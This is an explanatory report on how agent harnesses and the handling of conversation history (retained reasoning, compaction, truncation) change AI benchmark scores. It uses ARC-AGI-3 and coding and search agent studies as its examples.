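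The 25-point gain combines the effects of both changes. OpenAI writes that compaction brought a further improvement but gives no separate score for either setting. Two more runs would have separated the effects, one with retained reasoning and truncation and one with discarded reasoning and compaction. The limits also differed, with OpenAI's set at 175,000 tokens and the official one at 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two similar because most of the text is game grids, in which each cell becomes one token. But retained reasoning is closer to ordinary prose, in which a token usually covers several characters, so OpenAI's harness probably had room for somewhat more text.

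OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells both the model and the API, and its article recommends these settings to developers and evaluators. But any customer can use the settings, so others can check the result. ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to test all models under the same conditions. Which of the two scores is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison.

A third figure for Sol, 7.8%, is the most often quoted, but it is not comparable with 38.3% because the two come from different sets of games. The 7.8% comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard, where *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. The leaderboard uses the Semi-Private set, games that ARC Prize does not publish but does send to model providers' systems during testing. OpenAI's 13.3% and 38.3% both come from the public set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put 7.8% beside 38.3%, which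 makes a nearly threefold rise look almost fivefold. There is no simple correction for the different games. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder and should produce lower scores, yet Sol scored higher on them in the official harness.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize soon ran a similar comparison itself on a newer OpenAI model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports the model's scores on the Semi-Private set in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose what notes to carry forward. One of Astra's notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

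ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
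| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best and worst effort settings are 45 points apart in the Standard harness but 3 points apart in the Provider Adapter. With effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Perhaps the model spends most of its extra reasoning in the Standard harness redoing work that the Adapter would have preserved.

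The scores aren't enough to confirm this, because the Adapter's are too close to 100%. With effort set to none, Astra was already within 3.3 points of it, so more effort could add no more than that. Measured by how far scores fell short of 100%, effort mattered at least as much in the Adapter. Going from none to max cut the shortfall by 42% in the Standard harness, from 64.8 to 37.3 points, and by 58% in the Adapter, from 3.3 to 1.4 points. But ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, and a difference of two points between single runs may be chance. Measuring how much effort matters in the Adapter would require harder games, on which its scores fell nearer the middle of the scale.

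The ceiling also limits the gap between the harnesses. At max effort, the Adapter could have added at most 37.3 points, and it added 35.9. The narrowing of the gap from 80.5 points at low effort is therefore weak evidence that a model depends less on the harness when it reasons more.

In the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with effort set to none as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain the result. A possible reason is that low effort moves some of the model's thinking from the visible notes, which the harness keeps, into private reasoning, which the harness discards. The difference may also be partly noise, since there was only one run per setting.

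The Adapter was cheaper at every setting, by a third at max effort and by more than half with effort set to none. The Adapter's cost also fell as effort rose. Each request sends the history to the model again, so a run with more reasoning but fewer actions can cost less overall. All twelve totals exceed the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run, so they may cover more than one run or be exceptions. ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, including public games. The Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on these and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

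#### Later figures

ARC Prize's results list, in a version that runs to 20 November 2026, still matches the table, with GPT-6 at 99.95%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the live version 99.99%. The draft's figure matches the Adapter's score at max effort, so OpenAI may have switched to its best setting. The article also reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, put the Standard score at 66% in a post. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in its opening lines that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%.

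Many reports compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW did too, but later pointed out that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the newer model, Astra, scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, a lead of 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the apparent 92-point improvement come from changing Astra's harness, along with a change in effort from max to high.

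The gap also appears in newer models, though its size varies. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize lists it at 97.72% without naming the harness, which was presumably the Adapter. If so, the three models gained about 30, 48 and 17 points. The 100% ceiling also limits these gains, since Fable could not have gained more than 19 points.

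### A coding agent with little room

Game grids are unusually bulky, and few users need an agent to solve puzzles. Coding agents instead fill their context with files, search results and test logs. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, to test a way of shortening this material. Both versions of the agent ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the same tool interface, context window and time limit.

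The control version showed the model the whole conversation in order. The run stopped when the conversation outgrew the context window, even if the repair was unfinished. The treated version began shortening old tool results once the model's input reached half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end. The limit on a result's length halved each time the number of newer tool results doubled. In one run, 26,684 characters shrank to 512. The task description and the model's own messages stayed intact, and the harness kept the full results in memory.

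Lewis scored each repair by the share of the task's failing tests that it made pass, then averaged the scores across tasks. A repair that makes seven of ten failing tests pass scores 70%, even though the task remains unsolved. Lewis tested three window sizes on the same 169 tasks.

| Context window (tokens) | Control: mean share of tests fixed | Treated: mean share of tests fixed | Difference (95% interval) | Tasks solved, control and treated |
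|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 28% | 49% | +21.1 points (14.1 to 28.3) | 43 and 72 |
| 43,008 | 54% | 60% | +6.4 points (0.5 to 12.4) | 76 and 87 |
| 262,144 | 69% | 69% | −0.3 points (−4.5 to 3.9) | 102 and 101 |

The effect is large in the smallest window because the control runs out of room most often there. A few files and test logs can fill 20,480 tokens before the model has made its first edit, and the control then submits whatever it has. Over the 169 tasks, the control took 3,280 steps in total and the treated agent took 6,517, so much of the benefit may come from being able to keep working. In the largest window, fewer than 1% of the tasks reached the limit, so shortening could prevent very few early submissions. An evaluator could therefore get almost any effect between zero and 21 points from the same two versions by choosing the window size.

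A control that truncated or compacted its history would have continued past the limit, and the gap between it and the treated agent would probably have been smaller. Lewis did not compare the rule with summaries written by a model. Shortening only partly made up for a small window. The treated agent reached 49% at 20,480 tokens, about halfway between the control's 28% at that size and the control's 69% in the largest window. That comparison is approximate because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times.

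The treatment also changed more than the history, so the 21-point gain is the combined effect of all the changes. When a detector found signs of stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit, it told the model to try something else. Other rules rewrote test commands into the expected form, blocked forbidden commands and cut oversized setup output. With the smallest window, the harness shortened the history in 140 of the 169 runs, told the model to try something else in 31, and rewrote commands in 117.

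With the largest window, the treated agent did no better than the control, even though the treatment still included the detector and the command rules. This suggests that most of the gain in the small window came from managing the history. The inference is weaker for FeatureBench, a benchmark where agents build new features. On its 183 tasks, an earlier version of the treatment raised the mean share of tests fixed from 23.9% to 30.7% even with the largest window, though each version of the agent solved only five tasks completely. Some of that gain may have come from the detector or the command rules.

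Lewis then tried the package, without retuning it, on three more models at the smallest window size. The mean share of tests fixed rose from 17% to 37% for Devstral, from 20% to 35% for Qwen3.8 and from 12% to 18% for Nemotron. Devstral was behind Qwen3.8 in the control version and slightly ahead in the treated one, but each agent attempted each task only once, so that change of order may be chance. The difference between Nemotron's 6-point gain and Devstral's 20-point gain is less likely to be. Lewis had also chosen the settings after earlier runs on tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be larger than they would be on unfamiliar work.

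A harness can also use the history to prevent redundant actions. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) tested Ledger, which does this in a simple coding harness by recording which files the agent has viewed and which edits it has made. On all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Ledger raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 56.2% to 64.2%. The agent made 11.7% fewer model calls, so, unlike in Lewis's study, the gain did not come from working longer. With Ledger, the agent solved 59 tasks it had failed without it and failed 19 it had solved. Running the same agent twice would also change some results in both directions.

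## How the content of the history changes success rates

Two agents can follow the same rule for keeping history and still see very different histories. By step 50, one may have a clean record of progress and the other a record of 20 failed attempts. Four things tend to grow together in a long run: the amount of text, the number of steps that depend on earlier results being right, the agent's own errors, and information that is irrelevant or scattered over many messages. If success falls as runs get longer, any of these may be responsible.

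To separate them, researchers change one factor and try to hold the others still.

| Factor | Manipulation | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Pad the history with neutral filler, or compress it | The steps and the facts they need |
| Dependent steps | Lengthen the chain of operations | The kind of step |
| The agent's own errors | Put wrong answers into the model's earlier replies, or correct them | The number and length of the replies |
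| Irrelevant or scattered information | Insert unrelated tasks, or give one task at once or over several turns | The facts and the final question |

Neutral filler is hard to write. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested padding on 80 decisions. Accuracy was 100% without padding and 96.25% with about 1,200 tokens of it, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy was only 75 to 80% with an earlier version of the padding, which happened to introduce a new name of the kind the task used and so added a distraction as well as length.

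### Natural, compressed and padded histories

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot*, tried to separate the number of steps from the amount of text. Nine models worked through chains of 2 to 32 operations, such as updating several account balances, following a variable through reassignments, or editing a short string. Each chain came in three versions:

- In the natural version, the model received one operation per turn and saw the whole history.
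- In the compressed version, it received the same operations over the same turns but saw only a carried-forward state and a window of recent history.
- In the padded version, it received all the operations in a single turn. Despite the name, this version contained no added filler.

Mittal measured the decline in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. At a success rate of 80%, for example, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds by 0.44 in the natural version, 0.69 in the compressed version and 0.40 in the padded version.

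To convert a slope into success rates, raise e to the power of the slope and multiply the odds by the result. For the natural version, e^−0.44 is 0.644. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 2 steps therefore has odds of 4 × 0.644 = 2.58 at 4 steps, which is a success rate of 2.58 / 3.58 = 72%. Repeating the calculation, with 80% as an invented starting point for all three versions, gives these rates:

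| Steps | Natural | Compressed | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 72% | 67% | 73% |
| 8 | 62% | 50% | 64% |
| 16 | 52% | 34% | 55% |
| 32 | 41% | 20% | 45% |

In the real data, the natural version did best at every length because the padded version started from a lower success rate. The columns reflect Mittal's results only in their steepness.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, and not the length of the context, drives the decline. The padded version supports part of this. Success fell at about the same rate when the model received everything in one turn, so a long exchange of messages is not needed to produce the decline. (The test found no significant difference between the two slopes, p = 0.51, which does not prove that they are equal.)

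The evidence against context length as the cause is weaker. Compressing the history shortened the text but also removed the model's record of its earlier work, and Mittal blames that loss for the steeper decline. So the experiment shows that the harm from losing the record outweighed any benefit from the shorter text. No version added neutral text while keeping the steps fixed. The history was also small, at 32 short instructions, so the result is little evidence of what happens at 100,000 tokens.

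In a fourth task, which was closer to ordinary agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. GPT-4o mini succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 20% of the time at 8 steps and 7% at 16. Mittal ran this task only in the natural version, so the results do not separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the text.

The paper also projects success rates for real benchmarks, but these projections are best ignored. They assume that an agent with per-step reliability r completes H steps with probability r^H. With Mittal's average r of 0.61, that formula gives 2% for 8 steps, but the paper gives 42%.

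Most of Mittal's models are small or old, but newer models also do worse on longer chains. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed features from web applications and asked agents to restore them by studying a working copy. The features depended on one another. For example, a user must create a board before editing a card on it. As the number of missing features rose from one to eight, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% to 64% and Claude Opus 5's from 96% to 32%. If each of eight independent repairs had a 96% chance of success, all eight would succeed 72% of the time, so compounding alone does not explain Opus 5's result. Longer chains may contain harder features, and the agents also spent less effort per feature studying the working copy.

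### The agent's own errors

An early mistake can cause errors in later steps just by staying in the history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduced the standard test for this. The test gives models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model receives a word and has to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge.

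Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, the length of the history is the likely cause. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors. Both effects lowered the accuracy of smaller models. The largest open models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as errors were added.

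Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training had led the models to produce correct answers instead of continuing a pattern. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the history did not include their earlier reasoning. If so, a harness that retains reasoning might bring the problem back, but the experiment did not test this.

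*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that a model can carry forward a single wrong value from its history. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a list of 400 records and numbered each one. When Serval added 10 to the number in one of its earlier replies, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20.

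Serval also placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. With the block, the model got the count wrong in 20 of 20 runs, compared with none without it, while its work on the current record hardly changed. The block made the input only about 800 tokens longer at step 100, so a nearly full context window does not explain the errors. Relevant information can also do harm. A list of codes that the model had already seen broke the count every time, even though the list was useful for another part of the task.

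In ordinary agent runs, errors also tend to follow errors, as the failed edits in SWE-agent showed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of repeated runs on the Toolathlon benchmark. After one tool call departed from the usual sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. The comparison controlled for the model and the task, but the errors were not randomly assigned, so a difficult stretch of a task could have caused several in a row.

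Visible errors may do less damage than silent ones. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered after the environment rejected an action. They did worse at remembering details over a long run when no error message prompted them.

### The same task at once or over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that splits a complete instruction into pieces and gives them to the model over several messages. In one example, the first message asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and later messages supply his rate of work, his target and the rate of melting. As a control, they also gave the model all the pieces in a single message, to check that splitting the instruction had not lost any information.

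Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score fell from 90% when the models received the full instruction at once to 65% when it was split across several turns. (The paper's headline figure, a 39% drop, is presumably an average of relative losses.) The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it. Their scores fell even though they had extra chances in the multi-turn version, where a correct answer at any turn counted as a success.

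*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) found smaller but still substantial losses in newer models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. The average loss across five models was 18.6 points.

To find out how much of this loss came from the models' own earlier replies, Li and colleagues replaced each of those replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write a new final answer. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the loss. They rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required function calls but fell by 13.3 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code were useful.

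Removing the replies also shortened the history, so Li and colleagues tested whether length explained the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points with these long replacements and 6.9 with short ones, so it came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the history.

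*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that removed most of the multi-turn loss in five models, although the test sets had only about 100 instructions per task. The loss matters less for agents that receive the complete task at the start, as on SWE-bench, than on benchmarks where a simulated customer may reveal the facts one at a time.

### Context rot and perfect recall

Context rot is a decline in a model's performance as its context grows. Studies differ sharply on how serious it is, but they use very different tasks.

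*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang et al., 2025) split each of 56 web tasks into two linked parts. For example, an agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks, up to a total of 150,000 tokens. Success rates fell from 40 to 50% without the insertions to below 10% in the worst cases. GPT-4.1 dropped from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%.

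The length of the history only partly explains the failures. After the insertion, the test placed the agent on the website of the last unrelated task, so it had to remember which site to return to. Agents without insertions presumably didn't have to navigate back. GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72% of runs, averaged over all lengths. The agents often continued with the most recent unrelated task instead.

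Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that search for obscure facts. The four open models they tested tended to give up, or to return a wrong answer that they flagged as unverified, long before the context window was full. Qwen3.5 did one or the other in 53.4% of its runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Prompting it to continue, up to twice per run, reduced this only to 53.0%.

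Harder questions lead to longer searches, so a lower success rate in long runs does not by itself show that the history reduced success. Xia and colleagues therefore compared runs of similar length by one model, GLM-4.7, and found that it generally gave up more often when more of its steps had been unproductive. Models also gave up on questions they answered correctly in most other attempts. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the researchers did not control how many failed searches each run contained.

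By contrast, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found almost perfect recall. They gave two models 12 facts, then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text at every turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 facts after 142 turns, and a DeepSeek model recalled them after 200. However, the models often summarised the conversation and restated the facts, so a recent copy was usually available.

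| Study | What filled the history | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | Distracting text and the model's own summaries | Repeat facts it had recently repeated |
| Chung and colleagues | Unrelated web tasks | Recall an earlier task, return to its website and finish the job |
| Xia and colleagues | The agent's own searches, many of them failed | Keep looking for an answer that was not in the history |
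| Mittal | Earlier operations and replies | Apply every operation correctly to a changing state |

These results are compatible, because a model may recall a fact perfectly after 100,000 words and still fail to act on an old instruction, keep a count or continue a search. Recall tests are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do on a long task.

### Why compression hurts in one study and helps in another

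Mittal found that compression made agents worse, but Xia and colleagues found that it usually made them better. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. In the last row, the main agent passed parts of the search to sub-agents, which returned only summaries.

| Treatment of the history | Success rate | Tool calls per run | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | Ran out of turns or context |
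|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| Compaction at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 41.7 | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Compaction at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

*AgentSwing* (2026) splits the success rate into the chance that an agent finishes within its limits and the chance that its answer is right if it finishes. With the full history, Qwen3.5 always finished and was right 35% of the time. With compaction at 32,000 tokens, it finished 62% of the time and was right in 75% of those runs, for an overall success rate of 46.6% (0.62 × 0.75, after rounding). It also made nearly three times as many tool calls, so compaction seems to have helped mainly by keeping it searching. Much of the gain might disappear under a tighter limit on turns.

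Mittal's agents could not benefit in this way, because every version had the same number of operations. Their histories were also short enough to keep in full. Compression could help them only by removing distractions, but it took away information they needed.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* that shortening the history can lower success rates even when agents can recover the lost facts. They tested MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and can look up the same data again. Both compaction and truncation scored below the full history. Truncation matched or slightly beat compaction until the space for history became very small, when compaction scored 72.8% and truncation 42.2%.

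The summaries seem to have made the agent lose track of its progress. Min and colleagues went back to the last decision of completed runs, when the task was done and the agent should have ended it. The agent did so in 66.6% of samples with the full history and 44.6% with the smallest summaries.

Models did better on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task when they saw only the most recent turns, which seems to contradict Mittal's results. The latest total contains everything needed for the next addition, so a short window discarded old errors without losing useful information. Mittal's account task requires several balances, and once a carried-forward balance is wrong, the model may no longer have the operations needed to correct it. This difference between the tasks is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it.

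Compression is therefore most likely to help when the full history would end the run early or lead the agent to give up, and when the next steps need little of that history. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 and in the coding study with a small context window fit this pattern. Compression is most likely to hurt when the full history fits comfortably and the next step depends on exact details. No study has yet varied both conditions in one experiment.

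The quality of the compression also affects success rates. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that changing only the model that writes the summaries made a large difference to success on SWE-bench Verified. Min and colleagues improved their compaction by rewriting its prompt, and Kimi-K2.7-Code then did better overall than with its full history. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory, and these models beat others that relied on the full history. A poor result with compressed history may therefore come from a bad summary or from a model that hasn't been trained to use one.

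### Controlling for history

An evaluator can remove differences in history by running a task to a chosen step, saving the history and the state of the files and apps, and restoring them for each agent. Min and colleagues did this at 590 points where their harness had compacted the history into a summary. From each point, they let the agent continue several times with the recent messages in full and several times with the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or produced an error 10.8 percentage points more often. Earlier luck and task difficulty cannot explain this gap, because both sets of runs started from the same points.

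The choice of history can favour one model. A history recorded from model A may suit A better than model B, and a provider's hidden reasoning usually cannot be transferred to another company's model. One remedy is to record histories from several models and test every model on all of them. A fixed history also removes a real difference between agents, since a good agent would make fewer errors in its own history. Measuring that difference still requires scores from complete runs.

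Experiments that edit a history need an unedited control, because some failed runs will succeed by chance when an evaluator edits and retries them. For 40 conversations, Li and colleagues also generated new answers from the original history. The neutral replies still scored 35.8 points higher than those new answers. Edits also need repeated runs, because their effects can vary. When Li and colleagues reran 60 of their most influential edits twice, with the randomness setting at zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

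The harness should clear the history, the model's notes and any leftover files between tasks, unless the benchmark is meant to test memory across tasks. If memory carries over, task order can confound the results, because later tasks start with a longer history. Every agent should then run the tasks in the same set of orders, with each task early in some orders and late in others.

The tasks must also depend on the history, or the test cannot detect differences in how harnesses handle it. *CTXAgent* (2026) builds this dependence into long sessions. In one of its tests, the agent prints a random code from a file, the benchmark deletes the file, and a later question asks for the code, which now exists only in the conversation. An evaluator can change the number of tasks between the printing and the question to measure how success varies with distance.

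Evaluators should report success by history length, using lengths they set themselves where possible. Suppose easy tasks take 20 steps and succeed 80% of the time, while hard ones take 100 steps and succeed 30% of the time. Success will fall with length even if the history has no effect. Giving agents the same tasks with both short and long histories avoids this problem. If evaluators can't set the lengths, they should compare runs of the same task and keep separate counts of runs that gave a wrong answer, gave up or reached a limit.

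## Choosing the harness for a comparison

An evaluator comparing models must first choose a harness, including its tools and how it handles history. The evaluator can run every model in one minimal harness, use the general-purpose settings that each provider offers its customers, build the strongest harness possible, or use one made for the benchmark.

By the end of August 2026, GPT-5.6 had played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 in all four kinds of harness. In July, OpenAI reported the two lowest scores in the table. The developer Jeremy Berman put the model in an ordinary coding agent, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子*, 2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write out each game's rules as a program (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Bedi let agents learn from each other (*100% on the ARC-AGI-3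 public set*, 2026).

| Harness | Kind | GPT-5.6's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | Minimal, the same for every model | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | The provider's general-purpose settings | 38.3% |
| Berman's harness | A strong coding agent, with no code written for the benchmark | 73.7% |
| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | Made for this kind of game | 95.35% |
| Bedi's Arcade | Made for the benchmark, with learning between agents | 100% |

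These tests were not a controlled series. For example, the effort settings varied, and Zeng and colleagues replayed games that went badly. The scoring rule also magnifies the differences. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the benchmark divides the human baseline's number of actions on a level by the agent's and squares the result, up to a maximum of 100%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A harness that only reduces the number of actions can therefore raise the score a lot without increasing the share of levels completed.

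### One minimal harness for every model

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, models cannot run code or search the web by default, and the *Official Testing Policy* commits ARC Prize to declaring any exception. A comparison under these conditions shows which model does best with little help, because better tools cannot be the reason one model beats another.

A minimal harness also keeps human engineering out of the score. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system around it. François Chollet argues that ordinary people can solve these games without instructions or tools, so a truly general AI should too. The comparison is inexact because people usually remember the rules they have worked out, whereas a model in the Standard harness loses them unless it puts them in its notes.

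A shared harness can still favor some models, because even a minimal one contains instructions that models may interpret differently. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a change to the default prompt, which now explicitly invites the model to carry information forward and explains that the last action it mentions will be executed. Under the old wording, a model that didn't guess these rules could forget what it had learned, or make a move it had mentioned only in passing.

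The connection between harness and model can differ too. According to The Decoder, the dispute with OpenAI was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of API, without features that Anthropic's API already offered.

### Each provider's general-purpose settings

OpenAI objected that the official harness lacked retained reasoning and compaction, which the company uses in training and turns on in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness without these features is a poor guide to what users of those products will get. OpenAI also describes an earlier case in which a surprisingly low public score turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

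Testing a model with its provider's settings shows customers how well it works with the features designed for it. This is a weaker basis for comparing models, because the features differ too. If GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Argon this way, it may be because OpenAI's compaction is better than Google's. OpenAI advises evaluators to use its settings, which makes sense for its own models but doesn't show which settings suit a model from Anthropic.

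In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API user can turn on. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

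The rule clearly allows retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI offers to all its API customers. Berman's coding agent is a harder case. Nobody built Claude Code or Codex for ARC-AGI-3, but each is a complete harness, not an API setting, and each lets the model run code. The rule also doesn't prevent unequal help, since a provider that discusses testing with ARC Prize may end up with better settings than one that doesn't. Chollet said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had discussed at length how best to test OpenAI's models, especially with compaction.

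ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and treats them as answers to separate questions. This would have helped in July, when headlines reported that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, 38.3% to 30.2%. The scores came from different harnesses, games and effort settings. Sol played the public games at maximum effort. Opus 5 played the hidden Semi-Private games at the High setting, the only one that the short testing window left time for, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Finding out which model was ahead would have required running Opus 5 on the public games with Anthropic's equivalent settings.

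### The leader in December 2026

By December 2026, several newer models had scores in both harnesses. The table combines the figures Faisal reports with ARC Prize's list of results, which gives one score per model and does not name the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
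| Gemini 4 Carbon | Missing | 99.1% (harness not named) |

Fable leads Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness, but Astra leads by 2.3 points in the other column, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each truthfully advertise their own model as the leader.

Fable's lead in the Standard harness is the better evidence of a real difference, because the scores in the right-hand column are close to the 100% ceiling. Argon, for instance, trails Fable by 31 points in the Standard harness but by only 0.3 points in the right-hand column. The gap may be smaller there because Google's features make up for a weaker model, or because the games are too easy for both models once they can keep their reasoning.

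The list's figures for Astra and Argon come from the Adapter. If the two unlabelled scores do too, the only empty cell is the Standard score for Gemini 4 Carbon. Without that score, nobody can say whether Carbon is better than Argon at working with little help. Claude Opus 5.5, which ARC Prize listed in September, has no ARC-AGI-3 score. The list also mixes conditions over time. Anthropic's best score on it rises from 30.2% in July to 97.7% in November, but only to 81.2% in the Standard harness.

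### The strongest harness an evaluator can build

An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the strongest harness available, which may differ between models. Berman's test of Opus 5 shows how much a model can gain from a few ordinary tools. The harness consisted of Claude Code, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. The prompt did not tell the model to write programs, but it wrote 269 of them over the 25 games, totaling almost 12,700 lines. It wrote a parser for every game, to turn the grid into data its other programs could use, and built playable simulators of nine games. It completed 24 of the 25 games on a single attempt and scored 96.2%, at a cost of $540.

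Code is especially valuable on ARC-AGI-3 because only moves in the game count against the agent. With a working simulator, the agent can try a thousand plans outside the game and play only the best one. The gain may be smaller on a benchmark that limits computing time.

An evaluation result measures the model and its tools together. ARC Prize makes this point about PRO-LONG, a harness with code execution in which it also tested GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so their scores are not comparable with scores in PRO-LONG.

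Strong harnesses are also hard to keep equal across models. When Berman moved the set-up to Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 73.7% and took about three times as many actions. Opus 5's lead of 22.5 points may reflect a better model, a better coding agent or a better match between model and agent. Another evaluator with more skill or time might also build a harness that scores higher than both.

### Harnesses made for the benchmark

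A harness made for a benchmark shows whether a particular method can solve it and how much compute that takes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to this year's ARC Prize competition that ran an open model for nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. The agent tested its guesses with short bursts of actions and recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persisted beyond the context window. Its best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

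Such methods may later become part of the models. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects this of the best harness ideas because it has happened before. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

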